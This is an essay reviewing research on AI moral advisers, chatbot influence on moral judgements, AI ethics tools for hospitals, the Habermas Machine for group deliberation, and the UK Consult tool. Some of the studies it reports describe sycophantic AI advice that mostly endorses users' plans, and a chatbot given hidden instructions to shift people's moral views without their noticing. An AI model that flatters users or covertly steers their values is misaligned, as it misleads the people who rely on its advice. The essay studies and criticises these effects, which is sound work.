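*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the observation that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information, or because emotion distorts their judgement. Governments do too. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but tuberculosis and malaria, which made more people ill and killed more, did not.

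The proposed adviser would ask users what they value, or infer it from their answers to sample questions. It would then gather the relevant facts, rank the options by how well they fit those values, and leave the choice to the user. Its advice would always be conditional, stating what users ought to do if they hold those principles. A panel of moral experts would set some limits, such as preventing the software from ever recommending killing or stealing.

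In the hospital, the advice would depend on the principle the doctor entered. Patient A is more likely than Patient B to survive if given the bed. But the bed raises A's chance of survival by only 20 percentage points and B's by 40, so giving it to B saves more lives on average. Giving it to A saves more years of life on average, 7 (20 per cent of 35) against 4 for B.

A doctor who cares about both lives and years has to decide how much each counts. If saving a life is worth *L* years in itself, giving the bed to A is worth 0.2*L* + 7 years and giving it to B is worth 0.4*L* + 4. B should get it if *L* is more than 15. The software can show the doctor that the answer depends on *L*, but it can't determine what *L* should be.

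Giubilini and Savulescu mostly have private choices in mind, such as which eggs to buy. They suggest that people could choose a Catholic version of the adviser or a utilitarian one, which would aim at the greatest total welfare. This would work poorly in a public hospital, because a patient's chance of getting a bed would depend on the convictions of the doctor on duty. The hospital would instead have to enter its own published policy, and the software would check whether staff were following it.

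People may be fairly comfortable with AI enforcing moral rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from upholding a rule that someone else has made. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in the second role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. However, they were judging companies, not hospitals, and impartial enforcement does not help a patient if the policy itself is unfair.

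### An assistant that tests the user's reasoning

Lara and Deckers (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser leaves its user too passive. They say users need not understand how their values lead to the recommendation, and have little reason to reconsider those values once the software has them. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the recommendations to prompt users to reconsider their values. For example, a doctor who had entered "most years of life" might be troubled to see the software turn B away, and revise the principle. Both reactions are possible, and experiments are needed to find out which is more common.

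Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs instead of teaching them a doctrine. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks the facts behind the answer, asks what vague words mean, points out faulty logic, and describes what the main ethical theories, common sense and the law would suggest. It might also warn users when they are short of sleep, and advise users on how to carry out their decisions.

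Suppose the doctor proposes giving the bed to A "because she is more likely to make it". The assistant could point out that B would gain twice as much from the bed and ask whether that matters. If the doctor replies that A is young, the assistant could ask whether she would also favor the younger of two patients aged 45 and 50, and whether the hospital's policy allows her to consider age at all. The doctor might still choose A, but she would have a reason she could give to B's family.

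Lara and Deckers want the assistant to be neutral between moral theories. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that the assistant should promote only standards of good reasoning, such as consistency and accuracy about facts. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that the check against ethical theories and common sense comes close to moral content, though the assistant presents it as neutral information. The choice of questions can also favour one side. An assistant that always asked about years of life lost would push doctors towards younger patients, even if it never recommended a particular patient.

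A doctor with two deteriorating patients has no time for a long dialogue, so the assistant would be more useful while the hospital was writing its policy, or when staff reviewed past decisions. Medical ethics teachers have used software in this way. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who wanted doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and others, and the program repeatedly prompted them to say whether the hospital should respect his wish.

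Language models can now act as ethical collaborators or as opaque authorities. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, instructed five models to act as a Socratic questioner, a comforter, a rational counsellor or a model of virtue. Each discussed six dilemmas, including one about a doctor with one organ for two patients. The Socratic role had the highest average score for helpfulness, 5.95 out of 7, against 5.64 for the model of virtue. Wu and colleagues still ranked the model of virtue first, because their formula for the final score penalises uneven performance across six qualities, such as empathy and willingness to challenge the user. The ranking is weak evidence of whether any of the roles improves people's reasoning, because no real users took part and the scores came from two people, one of them the principal researcher, who read transcripts.

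### How chatbot advice changes moral judgements

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on moral advice from a chatbot. The experiment used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

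The researchers then showed these answers to Americans recruited online. Each participant read one answer, for or against, and was told it came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They then judged one of two versions of the problem. In the first, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, which most people consider wrong.

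The advice changed judgements in both versions. A later paper by the same researchers reports that, for the bridge, 63 per cent thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent when it had argued against. When the advice was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot therefore did little to protect them from its influence.

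Participants also underestimated the effect of the advice. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it, but that doesn't prove they were wrong, since many would have agreed with the advice anyway. The judgements they said they would have made are better evidence. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so these judgements should have been about the same in every group, but they still leaned towards the advice each group had seen.

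The experiment may overstate how much advice influences people in general. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably less likely to pass this test and less likely to be influenced. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each piece of advice moved people from the view they would otherwise have held.

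### Do the arguments matter?

An adviser that persuades people with good arguments is less worrying than one whose bare opinion is enough. To separate the two, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment in May 2023 and removed the arguments from half of the answers. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger:

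| Supposed source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant to think about and welcome any advice that lets them stop. This would apply equally to human advisers, but a chatbot is always available. By the time of this paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side, but the researchers caution that it could fail to recognise less obvious everyday dilemmas.

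A Russian experiment found that people conformed more to an AI when it gave reasons for its answers. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas. Some joined a video call with six people secretly working for the researchers, and heard four of them give the same unpopular answer before their own turn. Others heard what they believed was an AI, which gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On an index where a lower number means more conformity, the group who heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, close to the video-call group's 1.12. The group who heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56.

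Differences between the two experiments might explain the contrast. In the Russian one, participants heard a supposed AI give strange answers to one dilemma after another, so they may have needed a reason to keep taking it seriously. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment read only one answer. An official who used an adviser every day would be more like the participants in the Russian experiment, although their "AI" was only a set of recordings.

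Conversation with a chatbot can also shift moral views for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. In the smaller group it had pushed towards strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings did not change for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

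Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant. The effect is also hard to measure because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice its aim. Users of the Socratic design might also not notice if its questions all led in one direction.

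### A decision with real money

People have nothing at stake when they judge trolley problems. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

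Advice made no clear difference to how much people gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could easily be due to chance. They still rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

One reason may be that the chatbot mostly agreed with them. It endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model apparently adjusted its advice to each person.

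A model's tendency to agree with its users could do harm in a hospital even if it changed no decisions. Two doctors who leaned towards different patients might each consult the same model and come away more confident. An inspector who compared their decisions with the model's advice would find perfect agreement, and might suspect that the doctors had deferred to the model when its advice had been shaped by their existing views.

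The results of the donation and trolley experiments are compatible because people have plenty of practice deciding what to do with their own money and almost none deciding whether to push a stranger off a bridge. Allocating a hospital bed is a familiar decision for an experienced doctor, but perhaps not for a new one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, is closer to public service. The cadets' moral judgements also shifted with the advice, even though their education included ethical decision-making. They faced only one kind of trade-off and received fixed written recommendations, so the study cannot show how they would respond to an adviser they could argue with.

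None of these experiments compared an adviser that recommends with an assistant that questions. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a procedure that could be adapted for this comparison. Participants judge a dilemma, rate their confidence, and then read AI-generated arguments against their judgement from five perspectives, along with a statement that the AI has not found them to be wrong. Researchers could add a group that receives a plain recommendation and see which group gives better reasons afterwards. Asking people to decide first has had mixed results in factual tasks, so it may not help with moral questions.

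### A chatbot against a professional ethicist

Influence would be less of a concern if the advice were good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, in the style of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. All of the columns appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the model is unlikely to have learned Appiah's replies.

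People who did not know who had written the answers found the two about equally useful. When made to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time. The preference was clearest among members of the public, at 59.6 per cent. A panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose GPT-4's answer 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to show which answer such experts prefer.

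In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of those who had seen only the dilemma said they would rather have advice from a human expert than an AI. Among people who had read both answers, 53.2 per cent of those shown the authors' names preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those not shown them. Meincke and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice fades once people see its quality. But some of the fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may come from a change of question, because the first group said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which answer was more useful to the reader. The last two groups answered the same question, so the smaller gap between them is better evidence that knowing the source matters. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with a moral justification when they believed a human had written it, regardless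 of who actually had.

The results make it hard to argue that language models can give only shallow moral advice, particularly since GPT-4 is now an old model, but they don't show that the advice was right. A newspaper reader may find advice useful because it is kind, clear and easy to act on. The reader can also ignore it, whereas patient B's life depends on advice given to someone else.

### Hospital ethics committees

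Many hospitals have an ethics committee or consultant to advise staff and families on hard questions, such as whether to continue treatment that a patient has refused. This makes clinical ethics a good test for language models as moral advisers, because researchers can compare their advice with that of the committees and consultants.

Developers first tried to reproduce an ethicist's judgement in an algorithm. MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist who worked through sample cases, scoring each possible response on four duties and then saying which response was right. The duties were respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. The program looked for a rule that would explain all of the ethicist's verdicts. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it needed one definite answer per case and so could not learn from two ethicists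 who disagreed. Its advice was therefore a prediction of what one person would say. A hospital that used it would be applying that person's views to every patient, probably without discussing them.

METHAD, a prototype from 2022, used a network of factors whose weights it learned from clinical cases. It covered autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, but not justice. It could therefore address whether a treatment was right for one patient, but not which of two patients should get the only bed. The omission is understandable, since a fair allocation depends on information about everyone who might need the bed.

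Staff can describe a case to a language model in ordinary words, without a set list of factors, but it is hard to find out whether the advice is reliable. In 2023, *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* tested two versions of ChatGPT with a standard psychological questionnaire, in which they gave numerical responses to arguments about two dilemmas. GPT-4 scored 29 on average and the older GPT-3.5 scored 19, which the study describes as medium competence. Scores varied considerably between attempts, with a standard deviation of about 11 for both versions. Even a good score on a questionnaire would not show that a model can advise on a real patient.

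Inconsistency would matter a great deal on a hospital ward. If a model recommended patient A in four out of five attempts, two doctors who consulted it separately about the same patients would get different answers 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) without knowing it. A hospital could ask the model the same question many times and show staff how often it gave each answer, so that they could at least see that the case was close.

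A hospital could test a model on closed cases by checking whether its advice included a fact or a person's interest that the ethics committee had missed, and whether that advice changed with details that should not matter, such as a patient's job. These checks would be more informative than measuring how often the model agreed with the committee, because committees disagree with one another too. The hospital could also compare the reasons committee members gave with and without the model's help. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a more modest role, in which an adviser identifies and classifies ethical problems. This could be valuable where staff treat a moral choice as purely medical and never refer it to the committee.

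### Taking moral advice on trust

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts a moral view on someone else's word may believe something true without understanding why. Understanding means being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and apply them to a different case. Suppose a doctor gives a bed to patient B rather than patient A only on the basis of a model's output. If B's chance of survival with the bed then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, she cannot tell whether he should still get it. Had she chosen B because the bed improved his chance of survival more than it improved A's, she would know to choose A now, since the bed would raise B's chance by 15 percentage points and A's by 20.

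Krügel and colleagues' second experiment gives this argument some support. If people follow advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, an adviser can change what they do without improving their understanding, even if its reasons are excellent. When the person advised is an official, this lack of understanding is also a public problem. A's family may ask why she did not get the bed, and an official who can only answer that the model recommended B gives them no reasons to dispute.

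Officials often take moral advice. Doctors ask senior colleagues and ethics committees, and Giubilini and Savulescu point out that everyone sometimes relies on people whose moral judgement they respect. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines are different. In his view, people should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom and compassion, and they recognise these partly from a person's face, voice and bearing. In an essay for Media Evolution, *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller answers that readers judge the wisdom of authors they have never met. He thinks good judgement matters more than authority, and looks for two credentials: relevant experience and freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias.

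A language model has mixed credentials as a moral adviser. It has no stake in which patient gets a hospital bed, but it has never treated a patient, and its tendency to agree with users distorts its advice. A committee member usually has experience, and colleagues can ask that person to explain or defend a view. But a doctor benefits from this only if she takes part in the discussion. If she just follows a one-line verdict from the committee, she understands no more than if a machine had sent it. In Krügel and colleagues' experiments, people gave in to an unnamed human adviser at least as readily as to ChatGPT.

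### Losing the skill

Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the confidence and eventually the skill to make them. Lara adds that even an adviser that followed its user's values would probably not improve the user's moral reasoning, so anyone who lost access to it would decide as they had before. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people's values change and that people often cannot state them. People who rarely deliberate have fewer chances to discover what their values are.

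Some people seem to give up deliberating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices about spending, dating or careers were acceptable. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they adopted its verdicts as their own standards. These were private matters, and the conversations don't show whether the users reasoned better before they consulted the AI. To detect a loss of skill, a hospital would have to compare doctors who had used an adviser for a year with colleagues who had not, and have both groups decide and justify new cases without it. Trainees deserve the most attention because they could come to depend on the adviser before they acquire the skill.

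The argument is weaker against an assistant that makes its users do the reasoning, which is why Lara and Deckers prefer that kind. But busy staff may not want it, and a doctor who wants a quick answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Lara concedes that people may find constant questioning unpleasant, and that perhaps only those who already value self-examination will tolerate it.

### One adviser for everyone

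If most hospitals consulted the same model, its moral leanings could spread through the whole health service, much as a single decision system could make caseworkers' outlooks less varied. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper suggests that a model could pick up a moral leaning from what people write and reinforce it by repeating it to them. In the bed example, an update that gave more weight to years of life could move beds from older to younger patients across a country without a decision by any health minister or hospital board.

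Maier and colleagues' findings point to the opposite risk, that a model that adapts to each user would leave doctors as divided as before but more certain they were right. A hospital could find out which problem it had by describing the same two patients to the model several times, sometimes adding that the doctor favoured A and sometimes that she favoured B. If the recommendation changed with the doctor's opinion, the model would be of little use as a second opinion. If the recommendation stayed the same, the hospital would still have to decide whether it agreed with the underlying principle.

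## The Habermas Machine and group deliberation

A hospital choosing a principle for allocating beds could ask the people its policy affects. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States did this for kidney transplants. Critics asked whether the old rules were unfair to elderly patients and ignored medical urgency. Public consultations led to a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years.

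The Habermas Machine is a system of language models that Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground faster. It drafts statements that people with opposing views might all accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

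### How the system works

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written.
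4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's choice.
6. Each person privately criticised that statement. The system drafted revised versions, and the group voted again.
7. Each person said whether they preferred the first winning statement or the revised one.

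Suppose Ana wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Carol worries that 16-year-olds know too little about politics. The first model drafts three statements:

- X: lower the voting age to 16 for all elections.
- Y: lower it for local elections first, and teach politics in schools.
- Z: keep it at 18, and teach politics in schools.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
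|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Z | Y | X |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Carol prefer Y to X, and Ana and Carol prefer Y to Z, so Y wins both contests by two votes to one. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its weakest win.

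Once the group has chosen Y, Ben might write that the local trial should end if few young people vote, and the revised statement could include that condition.

A single wrong prediction can change the result. If the second model predicted that Carol would rank Z first and Y second, Z would beat both other statements and the group might never see Y. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may mispredict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence without knowing it.

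### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points |
| Revision with and without the criticisms | 245 in 50 groups | People ranked statements higher when the system had used their criticisms |
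| Reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose about as much as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were randomly chosen participants whom the researchers trained and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarise the opinions fairly or include the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

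The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 60 (80 minus 20). If the fifth person changes sides, the score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals one person changing sides in every five discussions. In 60 per cent of cases, participants said the discussion had not changed their view. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the winning statement, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

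To test whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers used software that places a text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements and a weight of 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because people in the minority criticised the first version. Opinions still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, depending on the experiment, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

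A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected residents who discuss a public issue. For the virtual assembly, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. The participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but views on Brexit did not change.

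These shifts could reflect political bias in the model. The researchers found no clear link between how far a group's statements leaned towards one side and how many people in that group moved to that side (p = 0.15). But this comparison could miss a bias that affected every group equally. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so the results also can't show whether people would have changed their minds just as much after an ordinary discussion.

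### How it differs from advice

The Habermas Machine starts from views people already hold and proposes wording for them, whereas a chatbot asked which patient should get a hospital bed may give an answer the user had not thought of. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject. Participants did reject some of them, and in a third of cases said their own original opinion expressed their current view better than the group's final statement.

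Schmitz and Bryson ask that officials be able to verify an AI system's output, which is hard with a risk score. Participants can check a group statement more easily. Ana needs no technical knowledge to see whether it reflects her opinion. However, she has not read what Ben wrote, so she cannot tell whether it is fair to him.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes so much time. This would let more people take part, but if people stopped reading the drafts, they could no longer catch a statement that misrepresented them.

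### Agreement without good reasons

The system looks for a statement that people will endorse, whether or not it is well founded. The system does not check facts, so if all five group members believe the same false crime statistic, their statement may include it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and say any real use should be part of a larger process. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate, but the virtual assembly did not include this stage.

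Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misunderstood Habermas. On this reading, Habermas wants people to be open to agreement but does not think discussion must end in it, and has called consensus "unattainable". The machine produces a winning statement every time, so a group cannot conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. The designers could reply that a statement may read "we agree on X but disagree on Y", and that people may accept it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. This is a good reply if the system produces such statements when a group is deeply divided. Since it selects statements for endorsement, a vague but agreeable one might win instead.

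### People never address one another

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the result "deliberation without citizens". Participants do not have to answer objections or persuade anyone. When they change their minds, they do so after reading a text that an algorithm selected for its likely popularity, rather than after hearing another citizen's reasons.

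But people may be more honest in private, where nobody in the group can judge them, and a confident speaker cannot dominate. In surveys, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses how democratic various systems are, describes the process as tightly controlled but says that writing criticisms encourages people to go beyond their first reactions.

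The experiments cannot show whether people lose more than they gain by not talking. The group without a mediator only read and rated each other's opinions, so Tessler and colleagues never compared the machine with a conversation. Talking may also build trust that people need once they have to live with a decision. Neighbours who had agreed on the wording of a parking policy might still refuse to cooperate if they had never met.

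### Who controls the wording?

Whoever chooses the questions and drafts the options has power over the outcome even if the vote is fair. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was about "further" increasing taxes on corporations, and Palomo Hernández notes that this wording can imply that these taxes have already risen considerably. A group could fix the problem with the questions fairly easily by choosing its own.

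The choice of candidate statements is harder to fix. If the model had never drafted statement Y, Ana, Ben and Carol could not have voted for it. The designers required only that no two candidates be identical, not that they represent a range of views. Participants can ask for a missing option at the criticism stage, but only if they have thought of it.

People may also accept the machine's wording too readily. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised by MINT Research, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and may not have understood design choices such as how it ranks statements. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but not necessarily that another voting rule might have picked a different one.

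### Does fluent consensus hide disagreement?

The minority's weight of 0.36 is good evidence against the charge that the machine ignores dissent in small groups. But the figure only measures how far a statement leans towards the minority's side. Suppose Ben opposes votes at 16 because he fears that parties will start campaigning in schools. A statement that recommends a cautious trial has moved towards his position, but if it doesn't mention schools, later readers are likely to think the group's only worry was moving too fast.

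Larger groups make this more likely. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who considered themselves in a minority less well than it represented others. The summaries had no vote or criticism stage, so they show the problem that the Habermas Machine's extra steps have to prevent. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that the order in which a model receives the opinions can affect its summary.

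Tessler and colleagues also expect that a statement for thousands of people could become short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But if one resident in ten shared an unusual view and every table's statement left it out, the view would be lost after the first stage even though 100 people held it. The organisers could prevent this by passing on a list of unresolved objections with each statement.

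### An AI facilitator in a live discussion

Google DeepMind researchers have since tested AI in groups whose members do talk to each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities after a five-minute text chat. In the larger of their two studies (675 people), every group had one round without AI and two with a language model facilitating the chat.

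The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having it. They most often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before. The share of money going to some charities also shifted by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues had not planned their analysis of this shift in advance, so the result needs to be tested in another experiment.

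The study doesn't contradict the earlier results, because its AI facilitator joined a conversation and didn't simulate a vote. Groups also knew that agreeing would give them more influence over the donations, which may have left the AI little to add. But the study shows that people's satisfaction is poor evidence of a fair process. A council that judged an AI mediator by a feedback form could miss the unequal participation and the change in where the money went.

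### AI summaries of public consultations

According to Oleart and Palomo Hernández, the Habermas Machine has only been used in experiments, and its designers say they do not intend to use it publicly. Governments already use AI for the related task of summarising public responses to consultations. The British government's tool, Consult, finds the main themes in the answers to each question and then assigns every response to one or more of them.

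Consult's first live use was in a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The UK Government says that Scottish officials refined the themes, the tool sorted the responses, and the officials then reviewed every response by hand. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page, reports that the officials left the tool's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses and that the tool had an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were correct with the share of all correct labels that the tool found. For example, F1 would be 0.76 if Consult assigned 100 labels and reviewers removed 24 and added 24 others.

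Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger check, using a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' were to each other's. However, the reviewers seem to have started from Consult's labels, since the evaluation counts how often they left them unchanged. If two reviewers each independently change 20 per cent of the labels, each agrees with Consult on 80 per cent, but they both keep the original label in only 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8). The tool could therefore look closer to the reviewers than they are to each other, regardless of how good its labels were. Automation bias would increase its apparent accuracy further, because tired reviewers may leave a doubtful label alone.

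A blind test avoids this problem by having people label the responses without seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated a similar tool both against blind human analysis and in a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend its work. Other departments could do the same on a sample of responses.

Checks may become less thorough as officials get used to the tool. Horton (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking its output. If 22 hours was their combined time, they had about 1.6 seconds per response and cannot have read them all.

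In Scotland, the differences between Consult and the reviewers barely affected the ranking of themes. That matters if officials want to know which concerns are most common. But one nurse who describes an unnoticed danger in a cosmetic procedure may be more useful to a consultation than a thousand people who repeat a familiar complaint. If Consult filed the nurse's response under "general safety concerns", the ranking would look the same.

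The people who responded are unlikely to discover such a mistake. DSIT's *Consult* entry in the government's transparency records says that citizens do not interact with the tool and that it makes no policy decisions. Officials check the summaries, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could check the group's statement. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that the people a summary represents should be able to contest it and trace it back to what people wrote. A department could start by showing a few hundred respondents the themes it had assigned to their answers and asking what was missing.
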